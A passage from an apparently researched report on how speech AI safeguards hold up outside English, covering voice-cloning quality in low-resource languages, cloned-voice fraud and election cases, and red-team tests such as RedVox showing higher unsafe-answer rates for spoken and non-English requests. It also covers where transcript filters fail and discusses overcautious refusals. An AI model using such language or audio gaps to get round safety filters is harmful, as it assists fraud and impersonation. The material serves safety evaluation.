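|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o card, August 2024 | Red teamers spoke 45 | Refusal, output voice classifier, content filter | Voice classifier: English, and all others pooled |
| OpenAI, GPT-Live card, July 2026 | Link to ChatGPT's list | Refusal, checks on speech in and out | Not reported |
| OpenAI, live translator announcement, May 2026 | Understands 70+, speaks 13 | Session classifiers | Not reported |
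| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card, March 2026 | Not reported | Content policies | Not reported |
| Meshram and Gubin, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS announcement, April 2026 | 70+ | Watermark | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind, speech translation page | 70+ | Watermark | Not reported |
| ElevenLabs, elections page, 2026 | 90+ in Eleven v4 | Consent check, blocked-voice list, content filter, watermark, classifier for its own audio | Not reported |
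| Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal, in the survey by Savoldi and colleagues | At least 8 | Safety training or filtering | Evaluation covered 8 languages |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Omni, in the same survey | At least 5 | Not reported | Evaluation covered English only |

Reporting on text models is somewhat better but still thin. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading language models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming. The two surveys are not directly comparable because Savoldi and colleagues counted all speech models, including some that may have been built mainly for English.

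Academic research has a similar imbalance. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from the main conferences and workshops on language technology and excluded the 28 per cent that did not concern the safety of language models. In 2020, they counted 6 papers that dealt only with English and 1 that dealt with another language or several. In 2024, the numbers were 118 and 35. The difference grew from 5 papers to 83, which they describe as a widening language gap. But the share of papers that went beyond English also rose, unevenly, from about 14 per cent to 23 per cent.

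Chinese came second to English in the survey, with roughly a tenth as many papers. Smaller languages appeared mostly in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, along with about 30 other languages. A paper that broad can report a low score in Afrikaans, but it has little room to explain whether the cause was a bad translation, an unfamiliar insult or a real weakness in the model. The survey included only papers from one group of conferences with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it would miss much of the research on synthetic-speech detectors, which often appears at speech conferences and uses other terms.

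### What laws and shared tests require

EU and Indian rules on synthetic audio concentrate on marking it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Their methods must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. A watermark that software could barely detect in Finnish might fall short of that standard, but the article doesn't require providers to publish detection rates for any language. A voluntary code of practice, first drafted in December 2025, covers technical measures such as combining watermarks with metadata and giving the public a way to check for them.

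India's amended information technology rules, which took effect in February 2026, require labels on synthetic audio and, where technically feasible, lasting metadata that helps trace its origin. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take appropriate technical measures to check the answer. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a platform whose detector works badly in one of them could miss unlabelled fakes or label genuine recordings as synthetic. The rules let platforms choose the technical measures and set no maximum error rate for any language.

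Government safety institutes have done more to compare languages, though mainly in text. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, institutes from several countries tested two openly available language models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated the same written prompts into each language, and people who knew the language checked the automated scoring. The results appeared in 2025. The exercise was a trial of methods, and no developer had to take part or match its standard.

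The UK AI Security Institute has a three-year partnership with ElevenLabs to study how well people can tell that they are speaking to an AI agent, and whether knowing this changes their behaviour. The results could differ between languages, depending on how well the agent speaks them.

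## How well cloning works in low-resource languages and what harm has followed

Testing can arguably wait in languages where synthetic speech is still poor. If no system can speak passable Wolof, researchers could concentrate on languages in which fraud with cloned voices is already possible.

Even if that argument is right about cloning, it does not cover other harms from speech models and detectors. A speech model that gives a Wolof speaker dangerous instructions does harm whatever voice it uses. A detector may also label a genuine Wolof recording fake, which can hurt the speaker even if nobody has ever cloned a voice in Wolof. For cloning itself, the argument depends on how good the technology has become, and in many low-resource languages it is better than one might expect.

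### Speaking a language and copying a voice

A system that supports many languages cannot always clone voices in them. Meta's MMS covers more than 1,000 languages, but according to *OmniVoice* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), it cannot clone a voice from a short sample and models each language separately. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS supports more than 70 languages, but Meshram and Gubin do not mention cloning in their announcement. The collection by Borodin and colleagues uses default voices even where the program could have cloned one, so it shows that free software can produce speech in many low-resource languages, but not that it can imitate a particular speaker of any of them.

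Several systems can now do both. The table's language counts for open systems come from *X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the exact figure for OmniVoice comes from Zhu and colleagues.

| System | Languages | Clones a given voice |
|---|---|---|
| Meta MMS | 1,000+ | No |
| OmniVoice | 646 | Yes |
| ElevenLabs v4 family | 90+ | Yes |
| Fish Audio S2 | 80 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 70+ | Not in the announcement |
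| X-Voice | 30 | Yes |
| MOSS-TTS | 20 | Yes |
| Qwen3-TTS | 10 | Yes |

OmniVoice, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released for anyone to download, lists by far the most languages of the cloning systems. Its developers collected 581,000 hours of speech from public datasets, including 206,000 hours of English and 111,000 of Chinese. Many of the smaller languages have about 10 hours each. To keep the large languages from dominating training, the developers repeat the recordings of small ones, about seven times for a language with 10 hours. A few languages have almost no audio to repeat, such as Ayacucho Quechua, with three minutes, and Haitian, with even less.

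Cloning no longer requires much equipment either. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute et al., 2026) describes a free model, tested in 35 languages, that clones voices in real time on a laptop or phone.

### Whether listeners can understand the result

Researchers usually measure intelligibility by running generated speech through transcription software and counting the errors. Zhu and colleagues tested OmniVoice this way in 102 languages. It averaged 4.0 wrong characters in 100, compared with 5.1 for recordings of people reading aloud, and its error rate was 5% or lower in 82 languages. They set no cut-off for "low-resource", but list the training hours. Afrikaans, with 4.4 hours, had an error rate of 3.1%, and Hausa, with about 18 hours, had 3.0%. In Wolof, the rate was 6.9% for OmniVoice and 12.2% for human readers.

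Cloning worked less well in other languages. The transcription software made 12.2 errors per 100 characters on cloned Burmese, compared with 6.8 on human readers, and 7.3 on cloned Amharic, compared with 5.0. It made 21.4 on cloned Yoruba, but it also made 18.0 on genuine Yoruba, so the transcription itself probably caused much of the error.

Synthetic speech is often cleaner and more standard than a volunteer's recording, which makes it easier to transcribe. OmniVoice can therefore have a lower error rate than a human reader without speaking better Wolof. Zhu and colleagues say that their system's performance has gone beyond what existing transcription software can measure.

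Native listeners rated X-Voice's Maltese clones 4.03 out of 5 for intelligibility, but Whisper, the widely used transcription program that Xu and colleagues used, got 69 words in 100 wrong on them. Whisper got even more wrong on genuine Maltese recordings, 76 in 100, so its error rate alone is a misleading measure of how well X-Voice speaks Maltese.

These listener ratings are the best evidence on smaller languages. For each of 30 languages, Xu and colleagues recruited 10 native speakers to rate 20 recordings for intelligibility and likeness to the original speaker. The table compares genuine recordings with clones from the first version of X-Voice.

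| Language | Words wrong in 100, genuine / clone | Intelligibility out of 5, genuine / clone | Likeness out of 5, genuine / clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6 / 2.4 | 4.35 / 4.63 | 4.23 / 4.40 |
| Romanian | 9.9 / 8.7 | 4.74 / 4.56 | 4.20 / 3.92 |
| Maltese | 76.1 / 69.4 | 4.38 / 4.03 | 4.35 / 3.88 |
| Latvian | 11.4 / 7.0 | 4.56 / 3.70 | 4.62 / 3.76 |
| Bulgarian | 12.6 / 9.3 | 4.55 / 3.05 | 4.45 / 3.03 |

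In Bulgarian, the transcription software made fewer errors on the clones than on genuine speech, yet listeners rated the clones a point and a half lower. The weakness also affects larger languages, as Japanese listeners gave the clones only 2.72 for likeness. Each language had its own small group of listeners, and some groups were stricter than others. Finnish listeners gave even genuine recordings 2.95 for intelligibility. Comparing clones with genuine speech in the same language is therefore safer than ranking the languages.

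The ratings also show that supporting many languages does not guarantee good clones in a particular one. Fish Audio S2 supports 80 languages, but Latvian listeners rated its clones 1.44 for intelligibility and 1.20 for likeness.

How well cloning works in a language seems to depend more on whether the developer trained the system on it than on how many people speak it. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an average error rate of 1.68 per cent across 30 languages and highlights strong results in Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Clark and colleagues tested the same model in Czech and Romanian, which were not in its training data, and found that it got roughly 30 words in 100 wrong in both. In their tests, Qwen3-TTS got about 2 words in 100 wrong in English, but 51 in Polish and 92 in Hebrew, which are outside its 10 official languages.

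Gaps of this size can close quickly once a developer adds the language. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, an older ElevenLabs model, Multilingual v2, got about 74 words in 100 wrong in Thai and 73 in Vietnamese, while OmniVoice got about 4 wrong in Thai and 1 in Vietnamese. Clark and colleagues measured about 2 errors in 100 for the newer ElevenLabs v4, but they tested only English, German, Spanish and Chinese, so that figure doesn't cover the smaller languages among the 90 or more that v4 supports.

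Synthetic speech is still limited in some languages. In *Towards Digital Preservation of Efik* (2026), five native speakers of Efik, a Nigerian language, rated several text-to-speech systems. The best, a version of MMS, scored 3.80 out of 5 overall but only 3.04 for its accent. The other systems did worse, and one scored 1.08. The speakers did not rate how closely the speech resembled a particular person's voice. These results give some support to the argument for waiting when it comes to fakes in Efik itself.

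### Whether it sounds like the person

Likeness is harder to measure than intelligibility, and most papers measure it by comparing speaker embeddings of the sample and the clone. On Clark and colleagues' scale, where 100 is a perfect match, ZONOS3-Mini scored 80.9 in English, 86.2 in Persian, 86.5 in Filipino and 80.6 in Hebrew. By this measure, likeness does not fall in languages with less data.

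But on the same read-speech recordings, the clones' similarity scores averaged 83.4 across all 35 languages, while pairs of genuine recordings of the same person averaged 70.7. A clone cannot resemble people more closely than they resemble themselves, so the score must partly reflect something other than the voice, perhaps the sound of the room or microphone. The developers had also used the same similarity software to train the model, which may have raised its scores.

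People can hear differences that the embeddings do not capture. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants distinguished genuine recordings of their own voice from synthetic ones with 87 per cent accuracy, mainly by accent, rhythm and melody. Listeners may notice no difference when the voice is a stranger's. Victims of fraudulent calls usually fall between these two cases, since they know the voice but do not expect a fake.

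*Voxtral TTS* (2026), which counts Arabic and Hindi as low-resource, asked listeners to compare Voxtral's clones with those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5. They preferred Voxtral in 73 per cent of Arabic comparisons and 61 per cent of English ones. The test used two speakers per language, and a preference for one system does not show how good either is.

Cloning is less consistent when the sample and the output are in different languages. Qwen3-TTS got about 4 words in 100 wrong in Korean with a Korean sample, but 13 with an English sample and 14 with a Russian one. Xu and colleagues think the speaker's original accent carried over and caused transcription errors. Their own system made about 3 errors in both cases. The cloned voice also sounds somewhat less like the speaker. In *TTSonic* (2026), Chinese speech scored 0.81 out of 1 for similarity when cloned from Chinese samples and 0.75 when cloned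 from English ones. Jin and colleagues concluded that the 18 open models they tested were generally not robust to changes of language.

All these experiments used large languages, but the case that matters most for speakers of small languages is when a recording in their own language is used to clone their voice in a large one. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026) comes closer to this case, testing samples in eight languages, including Maltese, that were absent from the model's English and Chinese training data. If an Efik speaker's accent carries over into cloned English, it may even make the fake more believable to people who know the speaker.

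### Cases of cloned and allegedly cloned speech

Fakes circulated outside the dominant languages well before the 2026 systems appeared. In late August 2023, a TikTok account called The Voice of Sudan began posting what it said were leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the Sudanese president whom the army overthrew in 2019. The recordings received hundreds of thousands of views. The Decoder's *AI voice clone of ex president reaches hundreds of thousands* notes that al-Bashir had not appeared in public for a year and was reportedly very ill, so a public denial was unlikely.

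According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1087*, experts identified several of the recordings as voice-cloned fabrications. The BBC's *AI: Voice cloning tech emerges in Sudan civil war* (2023) traced the words to broadcasts by a Sudanese political commentator. The voice was different, but the speech and pauses matched, which pointed to voice conversion, where software changes the voice in an existing recording but keeps the words and timing. Voice conversion needs no text-to-speech system for Sudanese Arabic because a Sudanese speaker has already supplied the language. This largely removes the reason to wait for such a system before testing safeguards. Checking the recordings depended on finding the originals, not on having a detector that worked in Sudanese Arabic.

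That method would not work on a fake generated from new text, because there would be no earlier broadcast to find. One possible example is a recording that a presenter's account on X shared in March 2024, in which a voice attributed to the head of the Sudanese army ordered the killing of civilians and the deployment of snipers. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* includes the recording in an account of deepfakes in the war.

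A disputed recording also appeared in Slovak, which has only a few million speakers, two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, voices resembling those of party leader Michal Šimečka and journalist Monika Tódová discussed rigging the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of manipulation with AI. The fact-checkers could examine it in Slovak, but it had already spread during the legal quiet period before the vote, when politicians and the media had less opportunity to respond.

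People can also dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. In April 2023, two recordings appeared of a voice like that of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, making damaging remarks about his own party. He said they were fabricated. The news site Rest of World asked independent experts to examine them and reported that the first clip's quality was too poor to judge whether it was authentic, but that the second was authentic. Researchers call the benefit that politicians can gain from such denials the "liar's dividend". Politicians can gain it even when no one has cloned a voice, as long as the public knows cloning is possible and has no trusted way to check recordings.

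Fraud against private individuals usually leaves less evidence. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who received a call from someone sounding exactly like an acquaintance named Ajoy. The caller said that a relative was in hospital, and the man transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour. Ajoy had not called him. Seth treats the call as a case of AI cloning but does not report its language or any forensic analysis, and a skilled human mimic might also have fooled the man. India recorded about 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025 but has no separate national figure for voice cloning, so this kind of fraud could be common without showing up in the statistics.

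Counts based on news reports have a similar problem. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the privacy-software company Surfshark found 235 election deepfakes, including videos, in media coverage from 46 countries. The United States accounted for 37 per cent of them but has about 8 per cent of those countries' combined population. American campaigns may attract more fakes, but American newsrooms and fact-checkers are also more likely to find fakes and write about them in English.

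A fake in a small language reaches such a count only if someone suspects it, finds an expert who can judge it, and persuades a journalist to report it. The politicians in these cases had well-known voices and a public that cared whether the recordings were real. A farmer who loses money to a scam using a relative's cloned voice in Efik or Wolof is much less likely to appear in any database, so the absence of reported cases in those languages is only weak evidence that none have occurred.

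## Do refusals and content filters hold outside English?

A plain cloning tool reads out whatever text it receives, but a speech model can refuse. For cloning, the most important requests for it to refuse are those to imitate a particular person, such as a politician or a relative. There seems to be no public test of how often speech models refuse such requests in different languages.

### Requests to imitate a named person

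OpenAI has come closest with its impersonation tests of GPT-Live, but it published no success rate for any language. IT Brief UK reported that the company also told customers GPT-Live has safeguards against imitating a real person's voice. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for a later version, GPT-Live-1.1, so the July results may not describe the current model.

OpenAI also reports how often GPT-4o refused a related request, to identify a speaker from their voice. An early version refused in 83 per cent of the cases where it should have, and the released version did so in 98 per cent. The model was supposed to help when the speaker was reciting a famous quotation, and its accuracy in those cases rose from 70 to 83 per cent. OpenAI does not break these figures down by language either.

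Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, have already made much of the material needed to test models language by language. They cloned celebrities' voices, used the clones to speak harmful sentences, and asked several models to identify the speaker and judge the words. Google's Gemini 3 judged the words correctly in 93 per cent of clips but identified the speaker correctly in only 36 per cent. Google may train its models not to identify people by voice, as OpenAI does, which could explain some of those failures. The researchers also translated sentences into 16 other languages and generated them in the same voices, but they published results by language only for judging the words.

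Results on other harmful requests are indirect evidence about impersonation. A model can learn to recognise a dangerous topic, such as bomb-making, in many languages, but a request to read a birthday greeting in a politician's voice has a harmless topic. To refuse it, the model has to recognise that the user wants an imitation and that the name belongs to a real person. Grammar can make that harder. In Slovak, for example, both of Michal Šimečka's names change their endings in "hlasom Michala Šimečku" ("in Michal Šimečka's voice").

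Scoring also differs, because OpenAI usually judges a spoken answer by its transcript, and a transcript can't show whether the answer sounded like Šimečka. Tests on other topics can still show whether safety training in general carries over to other languages, and impersonation refusals probably depend on that too.

### The RedVox experiment

The best evidence on spoken requests comes from Savoldi and colleagues' RedVox test. Most earlier tests used synthetic voices and only English. For RedVox, 52 volunteer researchers from seven institutions recorded harmful requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German.

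The volunteers started from 350 requests about crime, drugs, sexual content, self-harm and weapons, and 181 stereotypes, such as the claim that men who work in fashion are not masculine, all drawn from two written collections. The English speakers covered all of them, and the other groups covered half.

The researchers tested each request in several versions. In the spoken version, the volunteer said the harmful part aloud, for instance that they wanted to buy an unregistered gun, and the researchers asked the model in a short written message how to do it. In the other versions, the whole request was written, and it came either with six seconds of silence or background noise or with no audio. The researchers did not test fully spoken requests because models often misunderstand spoken instructions, which would have made the results harder to interpret.

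Only half of the volunteers agreed to have their recordings released, and the published results cover those 26 voices, including three in Spanish and three in French. The models ranked in almost the same order on the full collection.

Savoldi and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups. An answer was safe if the model understood the request and discouraged it, and safe by accident if it was harmless only because the model had misunderstood. It was controversial if it might be acceptable in some circumstances but not others, and unsafe if it helped with the request or endorsed it.

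Another AI model, GPT-5.5, sorted the answers from transcripts, and the researchers checked its labels against people's on 250 answers, 50 per language. Two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers measured agreement on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5's agreement with the final labels was 0.94 on whether the model being tested had understood the request, and 0.72 on whether the answer was safe, controversial or unsafe. The first two people's agreement with each other was 0.95 and 0.65, so GPT-5.5 agreed with the final labels about as well as they agreed with each other.

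But GPT-5.5 was lenient. The published precision and recall figures imply that people marked 51 of the 250 answers unsafe and that GPT-5.5 caught 29 of them, calling most of the others controversial. It caught 4 of 6 in English and only 25 of 45 in the other languages, where it also labelled five answers unsafe that people had not. Its totals were therefore a third too low in both groups, at 4 instead of 6 in English and 30 instead of 45 elsewhere. The reported ratio between the groups may therefore be about right, although six English answers are too few to settle the matter.

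Across the eight models, 5.1 per cent of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0 per cent in the other languages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers by language, rounded down to whole numbers, and the overall percentage of answers that were safe by accident.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | Italian | French | Safe by accident, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
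| GPT-realtime-2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 | 13 | 19 | 12 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 12 | 15 | 26 | 17 | 16 | 4.8 |
| Voxtral | 14 | 24 | 28 | 26 | 28 | 0.8 |

The gap came mainly from the open models, which are the last five in the table. Voxtral's rate rose from 14 per cent in English to 28 per cent in Spanish and French. The three commercial models stayed within about three points of their English rates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better in Spanish than in English.

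The raw percentages are not perfectly comparable because the English set had more requests and different speakers. Savoldi and colleagues also ran a regression that accounted for the request, speaker, model and type of input. The odds of an unsafe or controversial answer were 2.3 times as high in Spanish as in English, 2.1 times as high in Italian and 1.9 times as high in French. If one in ten English answers is unsafe or controversial, doubling the odds raises that to a little under one in five. In German the odds were 1.4 times as high, but the margin of error included no difference from English.

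The choice of model mattered far more than the language. Voxtral's odds of giving an unsafe or controversial answer were about 30 times those of GPT-realtime-2. Extensive testing by a developer did not guarantee safe answers. Microsoft evaluated Phi-4-Multimodal in all five of these languages, more than most developers have tested, yet up to 44 per cent of the model's answers in RedVox were unsafe or controversial, depending on the type of input.

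Spoken requests produced unsafe or controversial answers most often. With other factors held equal, the odds of such an answer to a purely written request were 0.38 times those for a spoken one. Speech was only part of the reason, because adding silence or noise to the same written request also made these answers more common in almost all the open models, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral.

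Audio also widened the gap between languages. In each of the four other languages, at least one type of audio raised the odds of a harmful answer significantly more than it did in English. A developer who tests a model only in written Italian may therefore overestimate how safe it is in spoken Italian. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o was almost as safe in speech as in text does not show that other models are too. Savoldi and colleagues also cite studies in which deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards worked better with other kinds of input than with text alone.

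### Harmless answers that are not refusals

GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers, but in 9.9 per cent of cases, and about 16 per cent in German, its answer was safe by accident. These accidents don't explain its low unsafe rate, which rises only from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent without them and is still the lowest of the eight.

Leaving out the requests a model misunderstood could greatly change its measured unsafe rate in a language it understands badly. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in such a language, misunderstands 70 and gives unsafe answers to 6. Its unsafe rate is 6 per cent, about the same as the average for English in RedVox. But it answered unsafely in 6 of the 30 cases it understood, or 20 per cent. If the developer then improves the model's comprehension without improving its refusals, the overall unsafe rate could more than triple.

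Text models, too, can give harmless answers because they fail to understand a request or can't reply in its language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten tool-using language models with harmful requests in seven languages. When the models answered without using a tool, only 2 per cent of their answers were harmful. Two larger models openly refused in more than 96 per cent of these cases. Among the smaller models, refusals made up 65.5 per cent of the answers in Lao and 54.1 per cent in Haitian Creole, and many of the remaining answers came from models that had not understood the language or could not reply in it. Counting only harmful answers would have made the two groups look much more alike.

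Researchers can deal with misunderstandings in two ways. RedVox keeps them in the results as a separate group, which shows what users would encounter. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) first checks whether the model understood each request and scores only those it did. This better indicates how the model will behave once its comprehension improves. But if the model understands only a handful of requests, the score will depend on very few answers, probably to the easiest requests. A test in a low-resource language should report results both ways.

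### From large languages to small ones

All five languages in RedVox have plenty of training data, so applying its results to Wolof or Efik is an inference. Most of the evidence for that inference comes from text.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals in 23 languages. On average across several model families, models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. They still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so poor comprehension can't fully explain the drop in refusals.

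The researchers then looked inside the models for the pattern of activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In most of the languages, this pattern ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models apparently detected that a request was harmful but often failed to refuse it. If so, teaching a model more of a language will not be enough, and developers will also need to train it to refuse.

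Other studies find smaller gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards outside English tended to be only slightly weaker, though this varied by type of harm. Human reviewers made the final decision on whether an answer was acceptable. The studies used different models, languages and requests, any of which could explain the disagreement.

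Safety can vary even between languages of the same country. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested three models in six languages, including several from India. Hindi and Marathi had high refusal rates and few harmful answers on average, while safety fell more sharply in Kannada and Gujarati. Using a larger model does not always solve the problem. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, Gemma-4-31B directly answered between 1.7 and 24.5 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the language. The rate was highest in Igbo, which has tens of millions of speakers.

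Open models, at least, will therefore probably give more unsafe answers to spoken requests in low-resource languages than in English. The size of the difference is unknown because RedVox covers no low-resource languages and the text studies do not measure the effect of audio. The best commercial models in RedVox had small gaps between major languages, but this does not show that they would do as well in low-resource ones.

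### Filters that work on a transcript

A content filter can stop a harmful answer when the model itself fails to refuse. AudioGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues built, works in three steps:

1. Whisper, a transcription program, turns the speech into text.
2. A small language model scores the text for 15 kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and misinformation.
3. The system compares the scores with thresholds and allows the audio, blocks it or sends it for review.

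A separate program scores the audio for things a transcript can't show, such as a child's voice, a gunshot or the voice of any of more than 6,000 public figures. A rule can combine the transcript and audio results, for example by blocking misinformation only when it is in a public figure's voice.

AudioGuard's accuracy depends heavily on its thresholds. With all of them set to 0.5, it was right in about 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 36 per cent at 0.1 and 40 per cent at 0.9. A filter tuned on English could therefore do much worse in a language where its scores tend to be lower.

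An error in the first step carries through to the second. In a hypothetical example, a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests when the key words are correct in the transcript, and 40 per cent when they are not. The key words survive transcription in 98 per cent of English requests but only 60 per cent of requests in a low-resource language. The filter then catches:

- in English, 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 40, or about 94 per cent
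- in the low-resource language, 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 40, or 73 per cent

The classifier works equally well in both languages, so the whole 21-point gap comes from transcription. A classifier that caught every request with correctly transcribed key words would raise the second figure only to 76 per cent. Transcribing the key words correctly in 80 per cent of requests would raise it to 84 per cent with the original classifier.

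Real transcription error rates vary even more than those in this example. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Whisper got about 5 words in 100 wrong on genuine English recordings but 76 on Maltese ones. These rates do not directly show how many key words are lost, because the classifier may still recognise a misspelt word, while slang and drug names may be transcribed wrongly more often than ordinary words.

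AudioGuard is one of the few filters of its kind with results broken down by language. Kang and colleagues report these results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high. They trained the classifier from a general-purpose model, using only English examples, and tested it in 17 languages.

| Language | F1 before training | F1 after training in English |
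|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 |
| French | 0.547 | 0.692 |
| Spanish | 0.523 | 0.689 |
| Arabic | 0.431 | 0.584 |
| Japanese | 0.428 | 0.573 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 |

Training in English improved the filter in every language, and Kang and colleagues conclude that good examples in just one language can make a filter more reliable in others. This supports the view that safeguards carry over. But English improved the most, so the gap between English and Hindi widened from 0.24 to 0.30. All 17 languages are widely spoken, and Hindi, which did worst, has hundreds of millions of speakers.

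The researchers translated the sentences with Google's software and then generated the speech, so a weak score could reflect a bad translation, an odd pronunciation, a transcription error or a poor classifier. These causes can't be separated using the figures. Translation can also change whether a sentence is harmful.

*IndicGuard* (2026) suggests that training data in the language can close much of the gap, at least in the classifier. Its developers trained a separate text classifier for each language on both general and culturally adapted examples. On users' requests, English scored 0.864 and ten South Asian languages scored between 0.836 and 0.851. Hindi scored 0.842, far above its result in AudioGuard, although the two tests used different material. These classifiers worked on written text, so errors in transcribing Punjabi or Telugu speech could bring the gap back.

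One remedy is to train the classifier on text that contains realistic transcription errors. Kang and colleagues did this by converting written training examples to speech and transcribing them again, which raised the classifier's average accuracy from 91.7 to 94.8 per cent. The same method could work in a low-resource language, but it needs synthetic speech and transcription good enough to reproduce the errors that recordings of real speakers would cause.

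### Classifiers that work directly on speech

A classifier could also check the audio directly instead of a transcript, as Meta's multilingual MuTox does to detect toxic content. This may be the only practical approach for languages that people seldom write, since they may have no usable transcription software.

*Protect* (2025) adds that a transcript omits tone of voice, emotion and background sounds, all of which can affect whether something is harmful. "I know where you live" can be a friendly remark or a threat. Public collections of labelled harmful speech are scarce, so Protect's developers generated speech from written examples in a variety of voices and added noise to some of it. A classifier trained that way in Efik would learn from synthetic voices that native speakers find poor.

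Classifiers that work directly on audio are not yet reliably better than those that read transcripts. On AudioSafetyBench, Kang and colleagues' own test, AudioGuard's transcript classifier judged the words correctly in 93.6 per cent of spoken clips. Gemini 3, which took in the audio directly, was correct in 93.4 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-Audio in 84.6 per cent. Savoldi and colleagues gave their automatic judge transcripts because judges that work on audio still perform less well. However, both tests used languages that Whisper transcribes fairly well. In Maltese, a classifier that needs no transcript might do better than one that relies on it.

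### When a safeguard blocks harmless speech

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. *AfriGuard* (2026), which develops safety classifiers for African languages, therefore counts needless refusals as failures too. It also notes that an answer can look like a refusal and still contain harmful information. In *Lost in Translation?*, the model GPT-OSS 20B rarely produced unsafe text, but the researchers considered it overcautious.

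Speech tests provide little evidence of how often harmless requests are blocked outside English. RedVox contains no harmless requests. AudioSafetyBench includes thousands of harmless English recordings that resemble harmful ones, such as news reports and safety training, but F1 scores combine missed harmful requests with blocked harmless ones. A score of 0.562 in Hindi could reflect many errors of either kind or some of both. OpenAI's warning about excess blocking by GPT-4o suggests that the problem exists outside English.

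Because most conversations are harmless, even a small increase in the false alarm rate affects many people. Suppose a voice assistant handles 10,000 conversations in a low-resource language, 20 of them harmful. Its filter catches 73 per cent of the harmful ones, about 15, and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, about 100. To match the 94 per cent that the filter catches in English, the operator lowers the threshold at which it blocks speech. The filter now catches about 19 harmful conversations, four more than before, but it also blocks 4 per cent of the harmless ones, about 400, which is 300 more than before. Better transcription could reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

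## Do consent checks, blocked-voice lists and watermarks depend on language?

Consent checks, blocked-voice lists and watermarks don't have to judge what a speaker means, so they are the voice safeguards most likely to carry over from one language to another. Tests of watermarks so far give little sign that they work less well in small languages. Voice comparison carries over less well, because the software picks up some features of the language along with those of the voice.

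### The sentence a customer has to read

A customer can pass a consent check only in a language the company offers. OpenAI publishes its consent phrase in 16 languages: Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Its guide *Text to speech* lists 57 languages that its speech generator supports, so 41 have no published phrase, including Arabic, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Urdu. Customers can request the current phrases through OpenAI's programming interface, and that list may be longer.

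A Swahili speaker who also knows English can read the English phrase, but must read it exactly and in an accent the software can transcribe. OpenAI doesn't say that the voice sample must be in the same language as the phrase, so the sample could be in Swahili. The software would then have to compare a voice speaking English with one speaking Swahili.

Microsoft avoids comparing voices across languages by requiring the consent statement to be in the same language as the recordings used for cloning. It publishes the statement's text by locale (a language as used in a particular country). The *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* describes the statement as a technical control for confirming that the speaker's voice matches the one in the recordings. The same-language rule makes the voices easier to compare, but it excludes anyone whose recordings are in a language with no statement.

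ElevenLabs seems to show its verification prompt in whichever language the customer selects for their voice samples, according to a summary on Plushcap, which aggregates company announcements. The summary doesn't list the available languages. ElevenLabs advertises clones that speak more than 90 languages, but it doesn't necessarily need a prompt in each one, because a clone can speak languages that its owner can't read.

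A consent check can work equally well across languages and still be ineffective. Some services, for example, relied on tick boxes, which work the same way in every language but don't prevent anyone from cloning a voice without consent.

### Recognising the same person in another language

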